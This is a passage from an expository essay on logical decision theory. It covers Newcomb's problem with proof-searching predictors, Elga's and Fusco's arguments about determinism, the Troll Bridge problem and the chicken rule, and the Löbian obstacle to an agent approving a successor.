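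Someone still has to construct the graph, and Soares and Fallenstein didn't know how to do this from a detailed description of the physical world. A method would have to recognise copies of the agent's algorithm, even in another programming language or disguised code. It would also have to account for programs that only resemble the agent's, such as an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise.

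Their other attempt is the search for proofs, which needs no graph because the agent can identify every copy of itself by proof. However, it works only when the agent can prove what its actions lead to. An agent that reasons with probabilities instead would have to condition on the mathematical claim that its program returns a certain output, as the misled agent in Newcomb's problem does. Soares and Fallenstein warned that this might bring back many of the problems with evidential reasoning.

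Another way to suppose an action is to suppose that a random bit chose it. Say the agent occasionally lets a random bit, independent of the axioms, decide for it. When the bit makes the agent two-box, the probability that the axioms are inconsistent is still one in a million. The agent can then ask what two-boxing is worth when the bit decides.

The answer depends on whether the predictor can foresee the bit. If a formula in the agent's code generates the bit, a predictor with enough time can work it out, and two-boxing is worth $1,001. If the bit comes from a physical source that the predictor can't foresee, the contents of the box don't vary with it, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing. Garrabrant observed under *Decision Theory* that private random bits that affect nothing else in effect give the agent a causal counterfactual. He also pointed out that an agent that really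 experiments will sometimes do something it can't undo, such as shutting itself off.

### Bets on the laws of nature

Deterministic laws of nature raise a similar problem. Together with the state of the world at any one time, they entail everything you do. Wolfgang Schwarz explains the difficulty for causal decision theory in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014). You can't affect the distant past or the laws, so it seems you should hold both fixed when you compare your options, but together they leave you only one option.

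Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013) uses this to construct its counterexample. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren, 2021) discusses a version in which a scientist is almost certain that a deterministic theory L is true. She must end a paper by endorsing or denying L, and she cares only about being right, so clearly she should endorse it.

On David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, we work out what would have happened if an agent had acted otherwise by considering a world that matches ours until just before she acts, when a small miracle makes her act differently.

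Suppose first that she endorses L and L is true. L and the past together entail that she endorses L, so L is false in any world with the same past where she denies it. If she had denied L, her denial would have been true.

Suppose that she denies L, but would have been right if she had endorsed it. Then L is true in the world where she endorses it, and that world has the same past as ours. If L were also true in our world, she would have endorsed it here too. She didn't, so L is false and she is right to deny it.

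In both cases, if she would be right to endorse L, she would also be right to deny it. Denying L is therefore at least as likely to be right as endorsing it, so causal decision theory permits her to deny a theory she is almost certain of. Ahmed argued that the only way to avoid this result commits causal decision theory to incompatibilism, the view that nobody acts freely if determinism is true.

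In another of Ahmed's cases, from *Causal Decision Theory is false*, the bet is about the past. Billy offers Suzie two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world causes her to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Whether P is true or false, Bet 1 leaves her $9 better off than Bet 2. But P is true if she takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1, so she is certain to win $1 with Bet 2 and lose $1 with Bet 1.

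Schwarz objects to this version in a later post, *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, arguing that Suzie can make P false by taking Bet 1, so P isn't outside her control. Ahmed also has a more precise version, in which the proposition concerns only the state of the world long ago and what a named system of laws entails about it. Schwarz thinks it is better to take the dominant option in that version, as a two-boxer would. But he agrees with Ahmed that you should endorse laws you have strong evidence for.

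### Elga's proof, applied to the boxes

Elga combined the two kinds of case into a proof that no suppositional theory can give the causal decision theorist both answers. Let D be a deterministic theory that you think is probably true. Let H say that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand now. You may face either of two problems:

- **Betting on the laws.** You endorse D by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down. You care only about being right.
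- **Newcomb on the past.** You get a large prize M if H is true, and a small prize T if you keep your hand down.

It seems obvious that you should raise your hand when you bet on the laws. In Newcomb on the past, a causal decision theorist keeps it down, because that gains T whether or not H is true. Whatever method of supposing you use, it gives probabilities of this form:

| Supposed action | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
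|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Keep it down | 0 | x | y | z |

The zeros are there because H and D together entail that you raise your hand, while D without H entails that you don't. Raising your hand is the better bet on the laws only if a > x + z. In Newcomb on the past, raising your hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Mx + T. Keeping it down is better for every pair of prizes only if a + b ≤ x. But then a ≤ x, which contradicts a > x + z.

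Newcomb's problem with a proof-searching predictor has the same structure. Let D be the statement that ZFC is consistent, let H be the statement that the predictor finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, and replace raising a hand with one-boxing. H is then true exactly when box B is full. If the predictor always finds a proof when the agent one-boxes, the same two entries are zero and the proof works as before. So no way of supposing can make the agent both two-box for every pair of prizes and bet on ZFC's consistency when it has to place that bet by one-boxing.

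In the causal calculation, an agent that is almost sure the box is full, and holds that fixed, must suppose that if it two-boxed, ZFC would almost certainly be inconsistent. The calculation therefore describes nearly the same situation as the inconsistency argument, so the values they give for two-boxing are within a dollar of each other.

The philosopher Cian Dorr would hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. On his view, if you had acted otherwise, the past would have been slightly different. In Newcomb's problem, this keeps the axioms consistent and lets the prediction change, so the agent one-boxes. Schwarz objects that the desirable past would obtain if you acted accordingly, but not because of what you did, and he doesn't see why such a past should count in favour of the act. Two-boxers make the same objection to one-boxing.

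Williamson and Sandgren would keep both the past and the laws fixed by allowing impossible worlds, in which you do something other than what the laws determine. They treat some impossible worlds as more like ours than others. A world in which Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is otherwise quite similar to ours, whereas one in which every proposition is true is very different. In the boxes problem, an agent that reasoned this way could suppose that ZFC is consistent, that the box is full, and that it takes both boxes. It would two-box, but it would also bet on ZFC's consistency.

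The parallel with the laws of nature weakens here. A small miracle is physically impossible but involves no contradiction, so Lewis can use ordinary possible worlds. A deterministic program cannot return a different output from the same input in any possible world, because arithmetic rules it out. An agent that reasons about its own code therefore needs something like impossible worlds, even if it follows Lewis or Dorr.

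Laws of nature also govern what you do, whereas the axioms of ZFC only help the predictor describe what the agent does. If ZFC turned out to be inconsistent, the agent's program would run exactly as before. James Joyce's reply to Ahmed depends on this difference. He argues that if D is true, one of your options is impossible and you don't really face a decision, so you can ignore the possibilities in which D is true. In the box problem, by the same reasoning, the agent could ignore the cases in which ZFC is consistent. But one of the program's two outputs is impossible whether or not ZFC is consistent, so Joyce's reason would apply to every case and leave the agent with none in which to compare its options.

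### Fusco's reply

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts Elga's algebra but denies that it refutes causal decision theory. Elga's proof requires you to use the same probabilities in both problems. Fusco replies that your probabilities can change as you deliberate, because the prizes affect how likely you are to choose each action. What you are likely to do is in turn evidence about what a predictor has foreseen, and Fusco treats the laws of nature as a kind of predictor.

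One of her examples concerns someone in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left either $10 in Hoboken, having predicted that the person would stay, or $15 in Secaucus, having predicted the trip. The person starts out 75% sure of staying, so on the causal calculation staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. If the person sets off for Secaucus anyway and becomes more confident of getting there, going looks better once that confidence passes 40%.

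In a second problem, a wealthier predictor has paid $20 into the person's bank account if she predicted that the person would spend the night in Hoboken, and another $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever she predicted. This is a Newcomb problem, and on the causal calculation the person should take the bus to Secaucus whatever the probabilities are. Someone who starts both problems with the same probabilities may therefore stay in Hoboken in the first and take the bus in the second, ending up with different probabilities in each. Elga's proof rules out making both choices with the same final probabilities, but not with the same starting ones. If the person faces both problems at once, the combined prizes create a new problem in which neither action dominates.

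Fusco assumes that you trust the predictor equally whatever you find yourself doing. This is reasonable if the predictor uses the true laws of nature, whichever they are, because if D is false, the predictor was never using D. But a predictor that searches ZFC still uses ZFC even if ZFC is inconsistent. The agent with s = 10^-12 and t close to 1 expects this predictor to be right if the agent one-boxes and wrong if the agent two-boxes.

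Fusco models changing one's mind with Jeffrey conditionalization, which keeps those conditional probabilities fixed while the probabilities of the actions change. As the agent moves towards two-boxing, its probability that the axioms are inconsistent would rise from one in a million to 99.9999%. It would end up confident that it had chosen well, but if the axioms were consistent, it would find box B empty.

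If the agent's choice doesn't depend on whether the axioms are consistent (s = t), the agent's probability that they are inconsistent stays at one in a million. The agent still two-boxes, because causal decision theory recommends this in every Newcomb problem, and expects to get about $1,001. Fusco's reply may let a causal decision theorist bet sensibly on laws or axioms, but it isn't meant to win the million.

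### Learning from results instead

An agent could also avoid conditionals about its own actions and learn from experience which recommendations lead to high rewards. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, set out a criterion for agents that learn this way over a long sequence of different decision problems. Unlike standard Bayesian theories, theirs doesn't assume that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high rewards come true. A computer with limited resources can meet this criterion.

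Suppose such an agent plays repeatedly against predictors with different theories, one in a million of which is inconsistent. Assume that each predictor can foresee when the agent will run a test, and that the tests are independent of which theories are inconsistent. When the agent tests the hypothesis "two-box and you will get $1,000,999", it earns an average of about $1,001, far less than promised, whereas when it tests "one-box and you will get $1,000,000", it earns the promised amount.

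The agent would thus learn the value of $1,001 that comes from holding consistency fixed, without a rule about which mathematical facts to hold fixed. It could also learn to two-box when it has found a contradiction that will lead the predictor to fill the box, because following a hypothesis that recommends this yields the predicted $1,001,000.

If the predictor couldn't foresee the tests, the agent might find the box full whenever it two-boxed as a test, and conclude that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. Once it two-boxed regularly, the predictor would foresee this and leave the box empty, so two-boxing would pay only $1,000.

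The standard also concerns an unending sequence of decisions and guarantees nothing about any particular one. Success over many rounds doesn't settle which side is right about a single round, since repetition can give even a causal decision theorist a reason to one-box. An agent that plays only once has no test results to learn from, and still has to work out what would follow from an action that it may be certain it won't take.

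## The Troll Bridge problem: an action as evidence against one's own logic

Sam Eisenstat devised a problem in which an agent has to doubt its own axioms, rather than somebody else's as in Newcomb's problem. Abram Demski presented it as a story in *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a river by a bridge, for a payoff of +10, or take a poorer route through the stream, for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses the bridge "for a dumb reason", a troll blows it up with the agent on it, and the payoff is −10. Otherwise the troll does nothing.

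In the simplest version the agent reasons in PA, and the dumb reason is that PA is inconsistent.

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | +10 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who thinks PA is more likely to be consistent than not should expect to gain by crossing. But the agent doesn't cross, because it proves that crossing would get it blown up.

### The proof

Demski's agent searches for proofs in PA that an action leads to some payoff, and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. This kind of search avoids the mistake in the five-and-ten problem. PA proves that staying yields 0, so the agent crosses if PA proves that crossing yields +10, and otherwise stays. The search has no limit on proof length, so the agent needs a halting oracle.

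Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves C.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays +10, so PA proves that too.
4. PA now proves that crossing pays both −10 and +10. It therefore proves that the agent doesn't cross.
5. PA can also check the proof in step 3 and apply the agent's rule to it, so PA proves that the agent crosses. PA is inconsistent.
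6. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. So if PA proves C, then C is true. PA can carry out steps 1 to 6 itself, so it proves "if PA proves C, then C".
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that crossing yields +10, because that proof would lead to the contradiction in step 5. The agent stays and gets 0.

Demski's version first supposes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem under that supposition. A commenter pointed out that this step isn't valid in general, because the theorem concerns what PA proves outright, not what follows from an extra assumption. The order of suppositions used above avoids this problem because both have ended before step 8.

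The agent's belief differs from the absurd one in the five-and-ten problem, where PA could prove which bill the agent would take. In Troll Bridge, PA can't prove that the agent stays, provided PA is consistent. If it could, it would also prove "if the agent crosses, it gets +10", because the first part would be provably false, and the agent would then cross. So PA doesn't rule out that the agent crosses, but it does prove that the agent crosses only if PA is inconsistent.

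Demski accepts the agent's decision to stay but objects to its reasoning. An agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. The agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain of disaster and reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

### Reasoning backwards from the action

Eisenstat's original problem, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, had no troll. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that it pays 10. Eisenstat used Gödel's theorem to prove that action 1 "pays 0".

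Suppose we add to PA the assumption that the agent takes action 1 and gets something other than 0. In this enlarged theory, PA must be consistent, or the agent would have got 0. The agent's search must also have succeeded, so PA proves that action 1 pays 10. PA can verify that the search succeeds, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. The added assumption is therefore a theorem of PA, and adding a theorem to a consistent theory can't produce a contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. This means PA alone proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0.

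One step in this proof reasons from the action back to its cause. The agent took action 1, so its search must have succeeded. This inference is logically valid, but when people ask what an action would lead to, they normally ignore what it implies about its causes and consider only its effects, as in a causal graph. Eisenstat concluded that nobody yet had a good way to do this with logical facts.

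He designed the example to challenge Scott Garrabrant's conjecture about logical counterfactuals, which says that if PA has a short proof that an action leads to some result, and only much longer proofs that it doesn't, then the result is a real consequence of the action. The conjecture has some appeal because an "if" sentence that is true only because the agent doesn't take the action may need a long proof that works through the agent's whole program.

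Suppose the agent searches only proofs of up to n symbols. The proof that action 1 pays 0 still works, and its length grows only as the logarithm of n. PA can also prove that action 1 pays 10, by running the agent and finding that it takes action 2. But every such proof is longer than n symbols, since the agent would have found a shorter one and taken action 1. Under the conjecture, the real consequences of action 1 are therefore a payoff of 0 and the inconsistency of PA. Intuitively, though, if the agent had taken action 1, PA would still have been consistent and the agent would have got 10.

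*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revived the idea after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, but according to an update to the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to the new version too. *Counterfactual Induction* nevertheless builds counterfactuals of this kind into a variant of logical induction. This variant gives definite answers about impossible worlds, but has to replace ordinary probabilities with something more general.

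### The chicken rule

Under the chicken rule, an agent immediately takes any action it has proved it won't take. This protects it against spurious proofs. Without the rule, an agent that could prove it won't take the $10 might leave the money because of that proof. With the rule, the same proof would make it take the $10, so its theory would have proved something false. If the theory is sound, no such proof exists. The agent therefore can't know its choice before making it, and it can compare every option.

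A probabilistic agent also takes any action to which it assigns probability zero, because the action's conditional expected utility would be undefined. If its beliefs are coherent, it never assigns probability zero to any action.

Demski's agent has no separate chicken rule, but it behaves as if it had one. Any proof that it won't cross yields a proof that crossing gives +10, so it crosses. Steps 4 and 5 of the Troll Bridge proof depend on this. The same behavior that protects the agent from one sort of misleading proof makes it vulnerable to the other, which Demski calls a catch-22. Removing this behavior would bring back the spurious proofs, which are much more common than troll bridges.

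### An agent that weighs the risk

An agent that balances risks against rewards ought to do better than one that insists on proof. Demski gives it probabilities that respect logic, meaning that anything its theory refutes gets probability zero. Its rule has three parts:

- If the probability of crossing is zero, cross.
- If the probability of staying is zero, stay.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and stay if they are equal.

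The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first part, the chicken rule.

Let C again be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Suppose the agent's theory proves C and the agent crosses. Because its probabilities respect proofs, the agent values crossing at −10 and staying at 0, so it can't have crossed to maximize expected utility. The chicken rule must have made it cross, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. So if the theory proves C, then C is true. The theory can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves C. The agent is then certain that crossing gets it −10, and it stays.

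Weighing the risk would have given a very different answer. If the agent puts the chance of being blown up at one in a million, crossing should be worth

10 × 0.999999 − 10 × 0.000001 = 9.99998.

The size of the loss makes no difference either. Demski notes that the agent would still refuse to cross if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001. At that loss, it ought to cross unless it was more than 99.99999% sure of being blown up. This agent is making a mistake, whereas the agent that acted only on proofs arguably wasn't.

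Sauer, commenting on the post, thought that an agent with a reasonable way of handling logical uncertainty would cross, because it would be confident of its own consistency and the expected payoff would be positive. That is a good reason to cross, so the troll would leave the agent alone. Surviving would give the agent some outside evidence that it was consistent. Demski replied that even a logically uncertain agent becomes certain of what it proves. If it finds the Löbian proof, it loses the doubt that should have let it weigh the odds.

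A later comment questioned whether the argument applies to agents with limited time. If "proves" means "provable in PA", an agent may not have seen the proof of C, so it may still cross based on expected utility. If it means "provable within the agent's search", the agent can prove only finitely many things, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to such a system. Demski took the second reading and answered that there are versions of Löb's theorem for bounded searches. He conceded that these versions need extra assumptions, since nothing guarantees that a limited search will find the right proof about itself. An agent that stops searching for proofs early enough may therefore get across.

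Stopping its reasoning early also solves the problem for an agent that can run its Newcomb predictor, and another commenter suggested that an agent that controls what it thinks about would handle both problems. Demski doubted this because the Troll Bridge proof is so short that the agent would have to stop almost at once, before its beliefs were good enough to act on. The commenter also proposed letting the agent discard a harmful line of thought and return to its earlier beliefs. Demski countered with a being that rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent has at some point realised this. An agent that realises it and then forgets is punished without knowing how to earn the reward.

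### Crossing as an experiment

One apparent fix is to have the agent cross the bridge occasionally and see that it holds. Agents that learn need to experiment like this anyway. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains that an agent can't observe the results of actions it doesn't take, so even in the five-and-ten problem, an agent that uses a logical inductor isn't guaranteed to settle on the $10.

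Demski argues that random exploration is close kin to the chicken rule. He gets from one to the other in small steps:

- Take an action if you have proved that you won't take it.
- Take an action if its probability is zero.
- Take an action if its probability is below some small number ε.
- Take an action at random with probability ε.

The early rules prevent an agent's logic from ruling out any action, and the later ones make sure the agent has some experience of every action. If the chicken rule counts as a dumb reason to cross, then so does a random experiment, since neither has anything to do with whether crossing is a good idea. The troll for an exploring agent therefore also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses as an experiment.

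The proof then works as before. Suppose the agent's theory proves that crossing in this round yields a utility of −10. Then the agent won't cross to maximize expected utility, so if it crosses, it is either experimenting or following the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases. Once the agent has found this proof, it crosses only as an experiment, and the explosion each time confirms its belief that crossing yields −10.

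According to Demski, a logical inductor that explores also eventually stops crossing when it faces a long series of bridges. It may cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 in each round and apparently learning that crossing is safe, until it finds the Löbian proof. He omits the proof of this claim, so it is not an established result.

In a discussion of policy selection, one commenter doubted the argument and proposed testing it by giving 90% of the starting money in the inductor's betting market to a trader that wants to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to 100% as soon as something is proved, this trader goes broke once proofs that crossing is bad begin to appear. *Passing Troll Bridge* concluded that an inductor of that kind "probably converges to failure". For the standard inductor, whose prices move more gradually, it found a different Löbian loophole that appears to allow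 failure. This result is weaker than Demski's claim because it leaves open whether the standard inductor must fail. A market that limits how many bets its traders can make may avoid the problem altogether. The agent might then continue to disbelieve that crossing is bad even if a proof appeared, and the step from "PA proves C" to "the agent values crossing at −10" would fail.

A learning agent that never reasons about proofs can also do badly if the troll punishes experiments. It may never find out that crossing by choice is safe, because the troll blows up the bridge whenever it crosses as an experiment. But if the agent starts out optimistic enough, it crosses by choice and keeps crossing. Demski doesn't count this as a real Troll Bridge, because the result depends on the agent's starting beliefs. The troll could instead punish anyone without a record of successful crossings, but then no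 agent could ever cross safely, and refusing to cross would be sensible.

### Whether the reasoning is a mistake

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the proof-based agent reasons quite sanely. On this account, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. The bridge would therefore blow up, so the agent concludes that it should not cross.

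Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that moving her queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. But she reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the rest, so she decides against it. She has counted the move as evidence that she plays badly, when she should first have worked out where it leads. When questioned, Demski conceded that it is reasonable to expect more bad moves after one that looks bad on other grounds, but not after one that looks bad only because bad moves are supposed to follow it.

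He came to think that the proof-based agent might count as sane under this distinction. It knows from the start that it can't prove the bridge safe, and that it would never risk crossing if its reasoning were sound. The agent that weighs probabilities lacks this justification, since it can cross as a calculated risk. This seems right, because that agent's only ground for being certain that crossing is bad is an argument about what it would do if it were already certain of it.

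Another commenter argued that an onlooker who has read the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but that the agent shouldn't use the same inference to decide whether to step onto it. Demski agreed. The misled agent in Newcomb's problem makes the same error when it treats what an onlooker would infer from two-boxing as a reason to two-box.

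A third imagined the agent defending itself by arguing that everything, including the agent, "controls" the consistency of PA, in the sense that PA would be inconsistent if a ball came to rest and also kept rolling. Demski replied that an agent can doubt whether PA is consistent without doubting that the ball will do only one of these things, because PA proves that it won't do both. But he accepts that defenders of proof-based decision theory may find it reasonable for the agent to think that it controls PA's consistency. If they are right, the problem is unfair and doesn't count against their theory.

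The result also depends on what the agent does when its proof search fails. If it crossed by default, crossing would no longer show that it had proved anything, and the argument would fail. Demski replied that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default action, and that the troll could also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default, though he hadn't checked the proof for this variant in detail. A similar change to the troll extends the argument to an agent that weighs probabilities and crosses when the two actions are tied.

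But if the troll could adapt to anything, the problem would count against too many decision theories. One commenter defined a bad reason as crossing when there is a proof that crossing is bad, and argued that almost any agent would then fail. Demski thinks the troll must punish only reasons that defenders of a particular decision theory would call dumb. A troll that punished everyone who disagreed with evidential decision theory would make the bridge impassable.

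### The Smoking Lesion

The Smoking Lesion is an older objection to evidential decision theory. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Someone who enjoys smoking has no reason to give it up, since abstaining won't remove the lesion. Yet smoking is evidence of the lesion, so maximizing conditional expected utility seems to require abstaining.

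Demski sees the same pattern in Troll Bridge as in the smoking lesion problem, with inconsistency as the hidden defect. Inconsistency makes the agent cross, as the lesion makes people smoke, and it separately makes the troll blow up the bridge. In both problems, the agent avoids a harmless action because it would be a symptom of the defect. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because he was never satisfied with how the original is set up.

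The likeness also suggests that proof-based decision theory is a kind of evidential decision theory. Both treat the agent's action as evidence. A proof-based agent adds the action to its axioms and derives what follows, while an evidential agent conditions its probabilities on the action. Demski has defended evidential reasoning against the usual criticisms, including the chess example, but says his defences don't work against Troll Bridge.

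### Blocking the proof

Eisenstat presented the problem as an argument for causal decision theory, using the term broadly for any theory with its own counterfactuals. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski explains where the proof fails under such a theory. The agent can assign crossing a counterfactual value of +10 even if it has proved that crossing leads to −10. It may then cross because crossing looks good, which the troll does not punish.

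This freedom has a drawback in Newcomb's problem. Demski considers a small version where one box holds $1 and the other may hold $10. An agent that believes the boxes' contents don't depend on its choice will sometimes one-box to see what happens. It finds the $10 and concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both. It never sees the result of the choice it didn't make, so it may hold this belief forever. Demski also argues that any agent whose counterfactual values differ from its conditional ones will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

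He therefore wants the two kinds of value to agree in every situation that actually arises, but to be able to differ inside a hypothetical. If the agent's counterfactual value for crossing is +10, then supposing that its theory proves C lowers the conditional value to −10 but leaves the counterfactual value unchanged. Under that supposition, the agent crosses for a good reason and the bridge holds, so a proof of C no longer makes C true. Löb's theorem then gives no proof of C, and the conditional value can also be +10, matching the counterfactual value in practice.

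Demski had not constructed a theory that does this. He could also have let the agent's beliefs follow logic a little more loosely, as some inductors do, but he found that unprincipled. Every other consideration favours a tighter link between beliefs and proofs, which would bring the failure back.

### The bridge and the boxes

| | Newcomb's problem | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms in doubt | The predictor's, which are stronger than the agent's | The agent's own |
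| Suspicious action | Two-boxing | Crossing |
| If the axioms are inconsistent | The box is full, and two-boxing pays $1,001,000 | The bridge blows up, and crossing pays −10 |
| Effect on the agent | It takes the suspicious action | It avoids the suspicious action |
| Strength of its belief | A probability that depends on its self-trust | Certainty |
| Löb's theorem | Not needed | Needed |

The argument from Löb's theorem works in the Troll Bridge problem but not in Newcomb's problem, because inconsistency is punished in the first and rewarded in the second. An agent with a proof that crossing is fatal would cross only if its logic were inconsistent, and crossing is fatal in that case, so the proof is correct. Suppose instead that the agent in Newcomb's problem had a proof that box B is full if it two-boxes. It would two-box whether or not the predictor's axioms were consistent. If they were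 consistent, the box would be empty and the proof would be wrong.

This is also why one belief is certain and the other only probable. In the model for Newcomb's problem, d is the prior probability that the axioms are inconsistent, and s and t are the probabilities of the suspicious action if they are consistent and if they aren't. The probability of inconsistency given that action is

dt / ((1 − d)s + dt).

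In Newcomb's problem, this fraction is close to 1 only if s is extremely small. In the Troll Bridge problem, the Löbian proof rules out crossing with sound logic, so s is exactly zero and the fraction is 1 for any positive d and t.

Occasional random choices help the agent in Newcomb's problem. They would also help on the bridge if the troll ignored them, because some crossings would then end safely, but they don't help against a troll that punishes random crossings.

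The agent on the bridge also cannot hold the consistency of the axioms fixed, a step that lowers the value of two-boxing to $1,001 in Newcomb's problem. It would have to calculate the value of crossing given that its logic is consistent. But it assigns zero probability to the case where it crosses and its logic is consistent, so the formula for conditional probability gives 0/0.

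## What it means for an agent to trust itself

An agent that is too sure of its own choice can reason its way into two-boxing, but one that doubts all its choices can hardly plan. Mennen saw this as a dilemma for his algorithm. How serious the dilemma is depends on what "self-trust" means, because people use the term for at least four different things.

| Kind of self-trust | Definition | Example |
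|---|---|---|
| Trust in one's proofs | Believing, for every sentence P, that if one proves P, then P is true | A reasoner who uses PA accepts "if PA proves P, then P" for every P |
| Trust in one's later beliefs | Believing now what one expects to believe later | A forecaster who learned that she would put the chance of rain at 80% tomorrow would put it at 80% today |
| Trust in one's later choices | Expecting to choose well when the time comes | A driver plans a route but not when to change lanes |
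| Confidence in one's present choice | Giving a low probability to being wrong in the choice one is making now | A chess player thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the move she is making is a blunder |

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed trust in one's later beliefs as a requirement of rationality in 1984. His reflection principle is

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r.

The principle is plausible when a person's beliefs change because she learns something or thinks for longer, but much less plausible when they change for other reasons. Someone who plans to drink all evening may expect to be certain at midnight that she is fit to drive, but she shouldn't believe now that she will be.

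A person can trust their later beliefs without trusting their later choices. A gambler, for example, may know that his beliefs about the odds will be accurate tonight and that he will bet badly anyway.

The argument for two-boxing relies on the agent's confidence in its present choice. In the model of that argument, s is the probability that the agent two-boxes if the predictor's axioms are consistent. The agent goes wrong because its s is tiny, and it can make this mistake without trusting its proofs.

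But these kinds of self-trust are connected over time, because a choice that lies in the agent's future today will be its present choice tomorrow. If the agent expects to doubt itself tomorrow and thinks the doubt will be justified, it has to allow for that doubt in today's plans.

### Approving a successor with the same axioms

An agent's trust in its own proofs matters most when it decides whether to build another agent. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) discuss an agent that builds a more intelligent successor. The agent can't check in advance what the successor would do in every situation, because a successor it could predict that well would not be any smarter. Instead, it needs a general argument that the successor will act well. They call this Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

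Suppose that both agents reason in PA, and that the successor acts only when it has proved that its action is safe. The natural argument for building it is:

1. The successor takes an action only if PA proves that the action is safe.
2. If PA proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes is safe.

The first agent can prove step 1 by reading the successor's code. Step 2 requires it to trust its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, PA proves step 2 only for actions it already proves safe, so the agent would have to examine the actions one by one, which is the work it wanted to leave to the successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which approve successors like themselves that approve successors in turn.

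Soares and Fallenstein state the wish behind the argument as "my own reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound as well." A reasoner that could prove in its own logic that its reasoning is sound would be inconsistent.

One reader suggested that the first agent need only prove that its successor will never act without a proof of safety and will pass the same restriction on. The first agent can prove this, but the proof only repeats step 1. An agent that settled for it would have changed its goal from taking safe actions to taking actions that have a proof of safety. The reader also wondered whether the restriction was too severe, because it would stop later agents from improving their logic.

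The first agent can approve a successor with a weaker theory. Suppose level 0 is PA, and each higher level adds the assumption that the level below is sound. An agent at level 3 can approve a successor at level 2, which can approve one at level 1, which can approve one at level 0. The chain stops there, and each successor can prove less than the one before.

This loss can be avoided. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), by the mathematician Nik Weaver, discusses two constructions from the tiling paper. Each produces an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a fixed level. Weaver also considers letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then has to trust only the second's judgement that a particular action is acceptable,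 which is an easier problem. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change.

The obstacle also applies to an agent that merely continues to exist. Demski and Garrabrant point out that building a successor that shares your goals isn't deeply different from keeping your own goals the same over time.

They also warn of the opposite error, in which an agent trusts its future self without good reason. In the procrastination paradox, an agent has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. Today it reasons that it can leave the button to tomorrow's self, who will make sure somebody presses it. Tomorrow's self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, and the agent never meets a contradiction that would reveal the mistake. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the results that avoid both problems cover only limited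 kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an outcome that is good enough.

Ordinary models of knowledge and belief run into the same difficulty. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three assumptions that, together with sentences that refer to themselves, are enough to derive Löb's theorem. For belief, they are:

- If you believe P, and believe that P implies Q, you believe Q.
- If you believe P, you believe that you believe it.
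- You believe everything that you can prove.

Standard logics used in game theory, computer science and philosophy make these assumptions and others, such as that whatever an agent knows is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that these logics become inconsistent when they allow self-referring sentences, and proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

An adversary could also exploit an agent's trust in its proofs. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) considers a policy that can conclude, about some claim, "if I accepted this, it would be correct". By Löb's theorem, the policy then accepts the claim. The adversary could choose a risky claim that comes true only because the policy endorses it. For example, "depositors will withdraw their money from this bank" may become true if a trusted regulator announces it. The announcement would then be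 true, but "depositors will leave their money in this bank" might also have come true if the regulator had announced that instead, with much better results.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

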